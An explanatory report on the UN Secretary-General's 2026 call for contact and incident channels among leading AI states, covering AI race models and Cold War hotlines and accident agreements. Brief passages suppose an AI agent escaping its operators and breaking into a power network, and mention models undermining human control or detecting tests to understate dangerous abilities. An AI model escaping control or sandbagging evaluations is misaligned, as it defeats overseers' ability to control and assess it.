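# International dialogue and transparency channels on advanced AI: the UN Secretary-General's call, the proposals and the record

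## What did the UN Secretary-General ask the leading AI states to do?

In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the countries that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) to open channels to one another so that they could stay in contact about the technology's dangers, share information about them and agree on some common limits. He made the request at a press conference in New York on 16 September and again in his farewell address to the General Assembly on 22 September. Both times he cited the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed nuclear weapons, and eventually reduced their stocks of them, while they remained adversaries.

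The technology at issue is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write, program and analyse across many fields, unlike one that only interprets X-rays or plays chess. A frontier system one year may be ordinary the next. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier systems. The leading AI states are those whose companies or agencies can build them.

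Shortly before Guterres spoke, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI among the industry figures who said around the same time that development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. In July 2026, a preliminary report by the UN's Scientific Panel, 40 experts who assess evidence on AI but do not regulate it, had listed "challenges associated with controlling the technology" among the risks of rapid, unchecked use.

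### The press conference and the farewell address

Guterres devoted nearly half of his remarks on 16 September to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), which carries the UN's news report. He named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. His first points were mostly general. The Tribune's *Can’t afford to ignore their concerns* quotes him as saying that every government has a duty to protect its citizens, including from AI, and that national action is limited against a technology that crosses borders.

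The Secretary-General said he knew of "the geopolitical divides and the temptations they might generate", as News' *UN chief warns world cannot afford race to bottom on AI safety* (2026) reports. The Tribune's *International cooperation is more necessary than ever* describes the temptation for each superpower to do as much as it can, as fast as it can, to stay ahead of the other. In response, he asked the countries with the highest capacity at the frontier to set up "mechanisms of contact, of exchange of information and some common guardrails". He added that he was "not referring only to the two biggest ones".

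That last remark leaves open which states are included. The United States and China are plainly the two biggest, but there is no agreed test for which country comes third. A country might qualify because one of its companies trains frontier systems, or because it controls chips or data centres needed for that training, and the two tests would produce rather different lists.

In his address of 22 September, Guterres asked the countries "leading this technological revolution" to share information on emerging safety risks, cooperate on testing and evaluation, and work towards common safeguards (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). He then asked all the leaders gathered in New York to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of ..." and to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "credible and independent oversight". President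 Xi Jinping of China, one of the two countries Guterres most needed to reach, did not attend the meeting.

The Secretary-General deliberately asked more of the countries with the greatest AI capabilities, saying they carry greater responsibilities towards humanity, according to WAM's *Guterres urges world leaders to de-escalate conflicts, strengthen dialogue* (2026). In the same address, he made the broadest version of his call for channels, urging governments to create them for dialogue, transparency and building trust, according to *Генсек ООН сравнил эпоху ИИ с периодом ядерного противостояния*, a Russian-language report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA.

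| Request | Date (September 2026) | Whom he asked | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between rivals | 16 and 22 | Leading AI states; on the 22nd, governments in general | A conversation |
| Exchange of information on safety risks | 16 and 22 | Leading AI states | A conversation, once they agree what to report |
| Cooperation on testing and evaluation | 22 | Leading AI states | Technical staff and shared methods |
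| Common guardrails or safeguards | 16 and 22 | Leading AI states | A negotiated text, plus verification if states are to rely on it |
| Conditions for "responsible pacing" | 22 | All leaders at the Assembly | Agreed danger thresholds and verification |
| Multilateral risk framework with independent oversight | 22 | All leaders at the Assembly | An institution |

### From a phone call to an institution

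These requests differ a good deal in what a government needs to comply. To stay in contact, the two sides need only a few named officials each, a line between them and perhaps a regular meeting date. To exchange information, they also have to agree on which risks are worth reporting. Each government must know about those risks in the first place, and it may not, because companies build frontier AI.

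Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They lower the risk that a state will misread its rival, for instance through notification or data exchange, without limiting what the rival can do. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European and North American states agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance. They could still hold the manoeuvres, but their neighbours had less cause to mistake an exercise for an invasion. Such measures appeal to states that distrust each other mainly because a government gives up some secrecy but no capability.

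Guterres's phrase covers both comparing testing methods and testing actual systems together. Two governments can compare their methods for evaluating a model without showing each other any model, which is close to ordinary scientific exchange. Testing actual systems together is more sensitive. A test of how well a model breaks into computer networks measures a danger to the public, but a rival can also learn from it what the model's owner could do to the rival's networks.

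Common guardrails require more trust than sharing information about accidents. A state can act on a rival's accident report or ignore it, but if it holds back a system because its rival has promised to do the same, it is exposed if the promise is false. It will therefore want verification, meaning ways to check that the other parties are keeping the agreement, such as inspections, monitoring and records that outsiders can examine. Whether verification is possible for AI is a hard technical question, because the forbidden activity may be a computation inside a guarded building.

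"Responsible pacing" is the most carefully worded item. Guterres asked leaders to advance the *conditions* for pacing, so that they could slow down together if they judged it necessary. He did not ask anybody to slow down. He had been just as conditional at the press conference. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he speaks of identifying when more powerful systems "may require stronger safeguards", and leaves it to others to say when that is. A government that thinks AI should go faster today could in principle agree to this, but it would have to accept that it might reach a point where it should stop, and somebody would have to define that point.

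The multilateral risk framework is the only request that requires an institution. Independent oversight has to come from a body separate from the parties, with staff, a mandate and access to what it oversees. Guterres has left the form of the 2026 framework more open than he did in 2023, when he supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he raised the framework again in a Security Council debate on 24 November, alongside common baselines for frontier systems and common methods "to evaluate and verify risks".

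There is some tension between asking a small group of powerful states to talk among themselves and asking all 193 members to build a framework. In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, Guterres had insisted that "a handful of countries or companies" cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports. The two positions can be compatible if the leading states use their channels to deal with the urgent hazards they create, and all members help write the general rules. But if Washington and Beijing settle the guardrails first, the other members may find that the framework has in effect been agreed without them. In the farewell address, quoted in Hindustan Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world*, Guterres warned against "the great fracture", a world of two blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems. A channel between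 the two largest AI states would make an accident between such blocs less likely, but it would do little to prevent the blocs from forming.

### Because they were rivals

Guterres supported the call with two arguments, the better known of which draws on the Cold War. On 16 September, according to The Tribune, he said that contacts over nuclear risk had existed despite the confrontation between Washington and Moscow. But on 22 September, according to BelTA, he said that governments should open channels on AI because of geopolitical rivalry, not in spite of it. At a turning point in the Cold War, he said, the strategic rivals had understood that they needed to manage shared existential risks, and they worked out mechanisms to reduce misunderstanding, contain escalation and prevent catastrophe. He thought AI now demanded the same clarity of purpose and urgency.

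The second version is considerably stronger, since "because" gives enemies a motive to talk, while "despite" shows only that they can. Two hostile governments with poor information about each other and the means to do great harm badly need a special line for asking whether an attack is under way. Friendly governments have little need of one. If that is right, the distrust between the United States and China, which is usually cited as too great for dialogue, is a reason for them to talk.

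AI may not resemble nuclear weapons in the ways that made those channels work. Governments owned the warheads and could speak for them, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. Guterres complained in the same address of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals. Two governments can share only what the companies have told them or what their officials have found out. He seems aware of this gap, since he told the Security Council in November that accountability must also reach the companies, but he addressed none of his September requests to a company.

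The Cold War record also contains two different kinds of measure, and Guterres mentioned both on 16 September: dialogue and exchange of information, and agreements to reduce arsenals. The Washington–Moscow hotline dates from 1963. The first treaty under which the two powers cut their nuclear forces, instead of capping them, came 24 years later, in 1987, and depended on intrusive inspection. The precedent therefore gives good support to the first two rows of the table, where a state gives up little, and weaker support to common limits on what a state may build.

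### Why a pause by good intentions would fail

Guterres also neither joined nor dismissed the calls from some people in the industry for pauses. He argued, in Xinhua's wording, that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not address the problem, and that anyone who believes development should slow when the risks become too great needs "more than good intentions".

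Such a claim usually rests on three arguments. If one company or country stops alone, its competitors carry on and reach the same dangerous capability somewhat later. If several stop but cannot check on each other, any participant that suspects the others of continuing has good reason to continue in secret. If the rules bind some more tightly than others, the most careful developers lose the most ground and will be less willing to take part next time.

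Global Issues summarises the remark as a warning about pauses limited to a few countries, which leaves out the word "unverifiable". That word matters most, because even a pause that every country joined would be fragile if nobody could tell who was keeping to it.

Guterres's warning about isolated pauses counts less against the slowdown under discussion that week than it may seem. Amodei had proposed coordination between companies and governments, so the two men were closer than the warning suggests. Guterres's claim is also convincing about the race as a whole but less so about any single accident, because a company that halts work on a system it cannot contain removes one particular danger, whatever its competitors do.

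The claim also makes his own requests harder to meet. If unverifiable pauses do not work, then "responsible pacing" also requires verification, which a hotline cannot provide. The modest requests may well be worth granting for their own sake, but granting them would not achieve the ambitious ones.

### What the UN can do about it

Guterres could only ask, because the Secretary-General has no power to give states orders. The UN Charter makes him the organisation's chief administrative officer, and Article 99 lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. Beyond that, he can only persuade governments, bring them together or embarrass them.

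The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, can debate anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations. It can also create bodies and pay for them. Its resolutions do not oblige a state to change its conduct. The Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty, but the treaty binds only the states that choose to join.

Only the Security Council can impose obligations on states that have not agreed to the particular measure, because under Article 25 of the UN Charter all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. A substantive decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The two largest AI states, China and the United States, can therefore each block any Council rule on frontier AI. Every row of the table, including the one with an institution, ultimately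 depends on states' consent.

Guterres has persuaded the members to create at least one body on AI. Business Standard notes that the Assembly set up the Scientific Panel in 2025 at his urging, though the panel only advises. The channel then taking shape between the United States and China had a separate origin. Two days before Guterres's farewell address, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a mechanism for notifying AI incidents, for Xi and President Donald Trump to consider at their summit that week. The proposal fits Guterres's first two requests rather well, but according to Slodkowski it came out of talks on a US-China dialogue.

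A reporter at the press conference asked whether the coming week, when top officials of all the member states would be in New York, was the perfect occasion for a world summit on AI. Guterres said there was no time to prepare one properly. He said a serious international summit "makes full sense at the right moment", but set no date. He also called it "absolutely essential to have everybody on board", meaning governments, companies, scientists and civil society. His concern about preparation is sensible, but the answer fits a little oddly with the urgency of the rest of his remarks. In July, when he opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, he had said that societies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, "including the people building it", according to the official text, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial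 Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

The Secretary-General had little time left to find the right moment, since his second term ends on 31 December 2026. In November, at a conference in the Caribbean, he asked member states to develop the risk framework by the next year, according to *Cursa contra cronometru pentru controlul IA. Apelul de ultimă oră al ONU*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. That deadline falls in his successor's term. He said he would firmly recommend that his successor see that AI is properly regulated, so that humanity keeps control of its world.

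## Why would rivals in AI gain from talking to each other?

AI rivals gain from talking when each faces a danger that the other can help prevent. Guterres argued that rivalry is a reason to open channels, but their value depends on what rivals share. Warning a rival of an accident is very different from telling it how far ahead one is. In some models of a technology race, knowing who leads makes disaster more likely.

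### What each side could get

A government that cannot see how far its rival has progressed must guess, and if it guesses too high, it will probably put speed before safety. The rival then notices and speeds up too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the atomic bomb as an example. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. American planners also overestimated Soviet missile progress in the late 1950s, encouraged by Soviet boasts. A channel can reduce this haste if it gives a government good reason to believe that its rival is not about to deploy something dangerous.

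Talking may matter most in the first hours after an accident. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, might escape its operators' control in one country and break into a power company's network in a rival country. The victim would see an intrusion from its rival's territory and could not tell whether a state or a criminal intended it, or whether nobody did. If the country of origin admitted the accident and explained how to stop the agent, the victim could test at least part of the story by trying the advice. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists the wish to avoid unintended escalation among the reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that one side's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other,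 and that diplomacy cannot entirely remove the danger. That seems right about long-term intentions, but a single break-in is easier to explain.

Some dangers cross borders without an attack. If developers in one country find that a common safeguard fails, systems built elsewhere may well have the same fault, since developers build them in similar ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems which undermine human control are now a major practical obstacle to safety testing. A government that warns its rival of such a fault also protects itself, because a disaster abroad could reach it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States reasoned this way in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.

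The two governments' interests conflict least over misuse by criminals and terrorists. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* estimates that such models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, so within a year attackers may be able to download a model, from whichever country, that helps them as much as a frontier system could today. National rules are a weak defence. If one country makes its laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA, an attacker can order from a country that does not. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States and China have already agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Cooperation on hacking would probably be harder than on biological weapons, because governments sometimes employ or tolerate hackers.

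The most ambitious gain is assurance that if one side holds back, its rival will too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. It assumes that racing with ordinary precautions carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, how close the two states are in the race, how much the winner gains at the loser's expense, and how uncertain the technology is.

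If catastrophe looks bad enough, both states pause without needing any promise. If they fear it less than the rival's victory, they race, even when both expect ruin. In the intermediate case, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust, each state prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race but fears pausing alone. Talks can help here because each state lacks only confidence in the other. In the case they call Preemption, at least one state would race even if it knew the other had paused, so talks cannot help much. Preemption is most common when the states are nearly level.

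*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion by treating the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Its formula defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. This result was almost inevitable because the formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both sides. The paper justifies this by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while loss of control over AI lies in the future. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about what governments fear and how soon they expect it. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause appears limited at present. Their paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of them have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

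### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that shows why talking about capabilities is delicate. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* + (1 − *s*) wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster that ruins everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

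A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The capability range μ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. When μ is 0.5, a team with no skill can beat the most skilled possible rival by dropping every precaution, provided the rival keeps more than half of its own.

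Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, choose the same *s*, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the extra risk ε of disaster in those cases gives it an expected loss of ε/2. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(2*e*), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 0.5 and full enmity, *s* is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity raises *s* to 0.5 and lowers the risk to 50%.

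If both teams now see both capabilities, the weaker team can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's by at least the size of the lead. It would then win with safety *s* − lead, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* is at or below lead/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, again with a maximum of 1. A leader with a narrow lead must therefore set its safety low to stay ahead. Two random capabilities differ on average by a third of μ, or about 0.17 here, so the average risk is about 83% at full enmity and 67% at half.

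Disclosure thus appears to make the race more dangerous than it is when no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. They also worked out a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability. The risk with two teams is then 1 − 2μ/(3(*e* + 1)), as long as μ is no more than *e* + 1.

| What the two teams know (μ = 0.5) | Disaster risk at *e* = 1 | Disaster risk at *e* = 0.5 |
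|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 75% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 83% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 83% | 67% |

Governments usually start from the middle row, where developers know their own capabilities but not their rivals'. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could plausibly argue that developers didn't even know their own, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or how to build it. Developers with working frontier systems know much more. For them, disclosing who is ahead leaves the risk unchanged at full enmity and lowers it from 78% to 67% at half enmity. In this example, talks that only reveal who is ahead leave the risk higher than it would be under complete ignorance, but developers are no longer completely ignorant.

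Talks that reduce enmity help in every version of the model. When each team already knows its own capability, as governments usually do, such talks help more in this example if both sides also disclose their capabilities. Starting from full enmity and private knowledge, halving enmity lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points, from 83.3% to 77.8%. Disclosure alone does not change the risk, but the two together lower it by about 17 points. A credible promise that the winner will not use its AI to dominate the loser would reduce enmity (*e*), as would sharing the benefits or pursuing a joint project. Enmity in this sense depends little on whether leaders like each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of a related strategic model, likewise finds that when competitors are only moderately adversarial, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

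The percentages are not forecasts, and the effect of disclosure depends on μ. If skill matters much more than corner-cutting, say at μ = 3 with full enmity, the paper's formulas give a risk of 15% when each team knows only its own capability and 30% when everything is public. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. Disclosure makes any close race dangerous, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

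### How luck changes the result

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher total always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the trade-off between safety and speed but added a number *m*, called decisiveness, that sets how reliably the better performer wins. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by 0.1, it wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. The older model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite and luck plays no part.

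In the new model, total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge now depends on *m*. With μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and riskier when it is above. The change is due to luck, because two states that can see they are level gain little from cutting corners if chance may decide the race anyway, so both become more careful. A state that knows only its own weakness keeps cutting corners for longer, because it imagines a strong rival. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put both risks at about 49.5% at these settings, so the gap is tiny even without luck.

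Nobody can measure *m* for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early on, while researchers are still searching for a method that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. Companies now make much of their progress by enlarging and refining systems they already understand fairly well, which suggests that *m* is rather high. If so, disclosing a narrow lead is more dangerous now than it would have been ten years ago, and the danger may grow.

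Neither model lets the rivals make an agreement or react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets them react. Its two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. At low risk, racing is the only stable pattern that Fudenberg and Koh find. At high risk, the firms can sustain pacing but not racing. At intermediate risk, they can sustain either, and which one prevails may depend on what each firm expects the other to do, so talking could plausibly make a difference there.

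Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a firm can develop a system in secret for some time, it can build a large lead before its rival responds, so breaking a mutual pause becomes more tempting. They wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Disclosure helps in their model because it exposes cheating on an agreed restraint, whereas the curse of information arises when there is no restraint and disclosure only tells the racers who is ahead. A new channel would therefore do better to start with accidents and leave internal capabilities until the two sides have agreed on some restraint that disclosure could help to check.

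### What rivals can safely tell each other

The easiest things to share are those that make accidents less likely without making anyone's systems more powerful. They are hard to separate from the rest because safety techniques sometimes also improve performance. For example, developers train models on human ratings to make them better behaved, but this also makes them more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues judged possible areas of cooperation by four risks: cooperation might advance the most dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They found two areas less risky than the others. One is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report to whom, because these mostly codify what both sides already know. The other is research into how to verify claims,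 such as those about an AI system or a data centre. Shared computing facilities are riskier because a partner can use them for its own projects, and joint testing is riskier because it may require access to the models.

How sensitive evaluations are to share varies greatly by subject. Tests for false or biased content reveal little, but a test of cyberattacks may involve details of the networks at risk. Elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's best performance, are especially sensitive because a rival can apply them directly. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" once produced much better results on many tasks.

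More recent proposals are more specific about what to exchange. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which kinds of information are in scope, such as incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that the United States and China notify each other before training large AI models above an agreed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends exchanging the locations of major data centres and updates on internal capabilities, to prepare for verification and to help judge when restraint is needed.

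| Information | What it would help with | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition of an incident and a standard report | Knowing when to send a message | Very little |
| Warning of an accident in progress, with advice on stopping it | Distinguishing an accident from an attack | That the sender has a system able to cause it |
| News of a safeguard that failed | Repairing the same fault elsewhere | How to defeat the safeguard where nobody has repaired it |
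| Results of cyber or weapons tests | Seeing a danger before release | Attack methods and national weak points |
| Elicitation techniques | More reliable tests | A direct improvement to the rival's systems |
| Data-centre locations and planned training runs | Preparing to check restraint | Possible targets, and who is ahead |

Researchers widely support sharing the less sensitive items. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argues that sharing much of the research on managing AI risks would put competitors at little or no disadvantage. The contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. This is good evidence that specialists on both sides see common ground, but weaker evidence about governments, whose security services may consider sensitive what a researcher would happily publish.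 The document also makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

### Could the talks themselves do harm?

People who distrust dialogue with a rival often worry first about leaks. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a guide to unofficial US-China meetings, distinguishes two kinds: participants may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or they may unintentionally reveal what their own side's systems can do. Leaving methods off the agenda limits the spread of knowledge reasonably well. Revealing capabilities is harder to avoid, because a side that honestly reports that an agent broke out of a secure computer network also reveals that such an agent exists.

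Governments can limit the loss by reporting an accident's effects, how to recognise it and how to remedy it, but not how the system caused it. If the accident has already hit the rival's networks, the rival knows most of this anyway. Silence would not keep everything secret either. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. The side that is ahead may even choose to share. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the leader gives a weaker rival other technical discoveries in return for not pursuing a dangerous technology, and finds that such pacts are sometimes self-enforcing.

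Another objection is that a government may use talks to buy time, discussing restraint while its laboratories catch up. Exchanging accident reports or setting up a telephone line gives it little opportunity for this, because neither leads anyone to slow down. The danger arises when the leading state gives something up for the sake of the talks, for instance by postponing a new system or relaxing its controls on chip exports. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion in their model. The leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, while the weaker state keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

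Restraint can make sense even though, as the objection says, the rival may well catch up. In the pacing pattern that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader pauses at a chosen point until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader accepts losing some or all of its lead because a disaster would be worse for it. A government that thinks the danger is small would reasonably refuse the same bargain. Whatever its view of the danger, a government can protect itself by making concessions only in exchange for steps it can observe, and never just to get a meeting.

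False reassurance is harder to guard against than leaks or delay, because the side receiving it does not know that anything is wrong. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival who helps develop a verification tool could hide a backdoor in it and then pretend to comply with an agreement. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. A channel for accident reports can mislead even without a backdoor. If a government takes silence on the channel as proof that nothing has gone wrong, it may relax its own monitoring just when its rival has something to hide.

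A rival government can also be honest but mistaken. Even if its companies tell it everything they know, they may not know what their own systems can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* asks for better tests because a model that can detect when it is being tested may understate its dangerous abilities. A government could pass on the misleading results in good faith. A warning that something has gone wrong therefore deserves more weight than an assurance that all is well. A government usually has little to gain from admitting an accident, whereas one that is lying or poorly informed would also say that all is well.

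## What did the Cold War channels do, and which could carry AI incidents?

Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union made five arrangements for warning each other about events that might start a war by mistake. A government with an AI accident to report would probably get more help from the wording of a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, and from the message centres the two countries opened in the late 1980s, than from the more famous hotline between their leaders. All five arrangements relied on each government knowing what its own forces had done, and it is doubtful that a government would know as much about an AI system owned by a company.

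### A line between two leaders

In 1958, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how badly the leaders needed one. In June 1963 the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which Kennedy (1963) called "a limited but practical step forward in arms control".

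The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones. They sent encoded text along a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. The designers preferred writing because a leader on the telephone might lose his temper, and an interpreter might make a mistake. The American terminal is in the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, and linguists helped run it from the start.

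The memorandum mainly required each government to keep its end of the line working at all times and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. It did not require anyone to reply. It also did not list the occasions for using the line, because the American negotiators thought a list neither necessary nor desirable.

eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* reports that the first real message told Moscow officially of Kennedy's assassination. The first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked President Lyndon Johnson to put pressure on Israel to stop, and Johnson answered about an hour later. The two sides exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the US Office of the Historian's *217. Editorial Note*.

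The exchange that most resembles an AI incident report took place on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American ship in the Mediterranean. Johnson told Kosygin at once. Kosygin, who had not heard of the attack, passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The official American account of the memorandum credits the hotline with preventing misunderstanding of US fleet movements during the war. The event was unexpected, one side knew more about it than the other, and the sender gave up very little by explaining it promptly.

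The hotline helped less at other points in the crisis. Simon and Simon note that it went unused during the three weeks before the war, as tensions grew. They suspect that the Soviet leadership drafted its first message in advance, to gain time for its allies. On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to threaten "necessary actions", including military ones, if Israel did not stop. Six messages followed in just over three hours, and the fighting ended, but Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the calm American replies.

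The line also let leaders exchange threats faster than their own diplomats could tell them what the threats might lead to. Moscow told a KGB officer to find out informally how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but his lunch with an American official came too late to matter. Simon and Simon conclude that the record only partly supports Johnson's claim that the hotline eased the crisis. They count 11 known episodes in which either side used it during the Cold War, but scholars have ready access only to the 1967 messages.

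### Accidents and collisions

The 1971 agreement dealt with a narrower danger. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, one working group discussed how to exchange information after a nuclear incident and another discussed improvements to the hotline, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The two governments signed agreements on both subjects on 30 September 1971.

Under the accidents agreement, each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must immediately try to make it harmless. Each side must also report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. Urgent messages go over the hotline, as FAS's *Accidents Measures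 Agreement* notes. The agreement has no expiry date.

The word "unexplained" matters because a government does not have to establish the cause before it sends a warning. The agreement also requires warnings from both the owner of the weapon and the side that sees something strange on its screens. However, the agreement has not decided the outcome of any well-known crisis, so the case for copying it rests more on its wording than on its record.

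The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 was a response to collisions between American and Soviet ships and threatening movements by both navies' ships and aircraft. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The two sides reached agreement after only two nine-day sessions, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to the naval staffs who negotiated it and their success in keeping it away from politics. The agreement requires ships to take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations, avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic and keep a safe distance when they watch each other.

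Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. This is good evidence that navies approved of the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules improved safety. Showing that they prevented collisions would require yearly counts made in the same way before and after 1972. Even a sharp fall would be hard to attribute to the rules, because relations between the superpowers improved in the same years.

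### Offices that never close

The idea for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers came from a group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. Warner had signed the 1972 agreement as navy secretary. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes three events in autumn 1983 that helped the group's case: Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and Moscow misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a nuclear strike.

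Nunn and Warner wanted centres that would watch for incidents around the clock and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. Under the less ambitious 1987 agreement, each country set up an office to exchange the notices that other treaties require. The Americans put theirs in the State Department and the Soviets put theirs in the defence ministry. The American staff translate each incoming message and pass it to the agencies concerned. Staff at both offices also test the line together every two hours.

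One of their first jobs was to carry notices of missile launches. The 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' warning before either side launches a long-range missile from land or from a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and remains valid for four days in case of delay. According to a White House fact sheet from the Reagan Library (1988), both governments signed two days after the Soviets accepted the idea. They could move so fast because their arms-control negotiators had already drafted similar procedures for another treaty.

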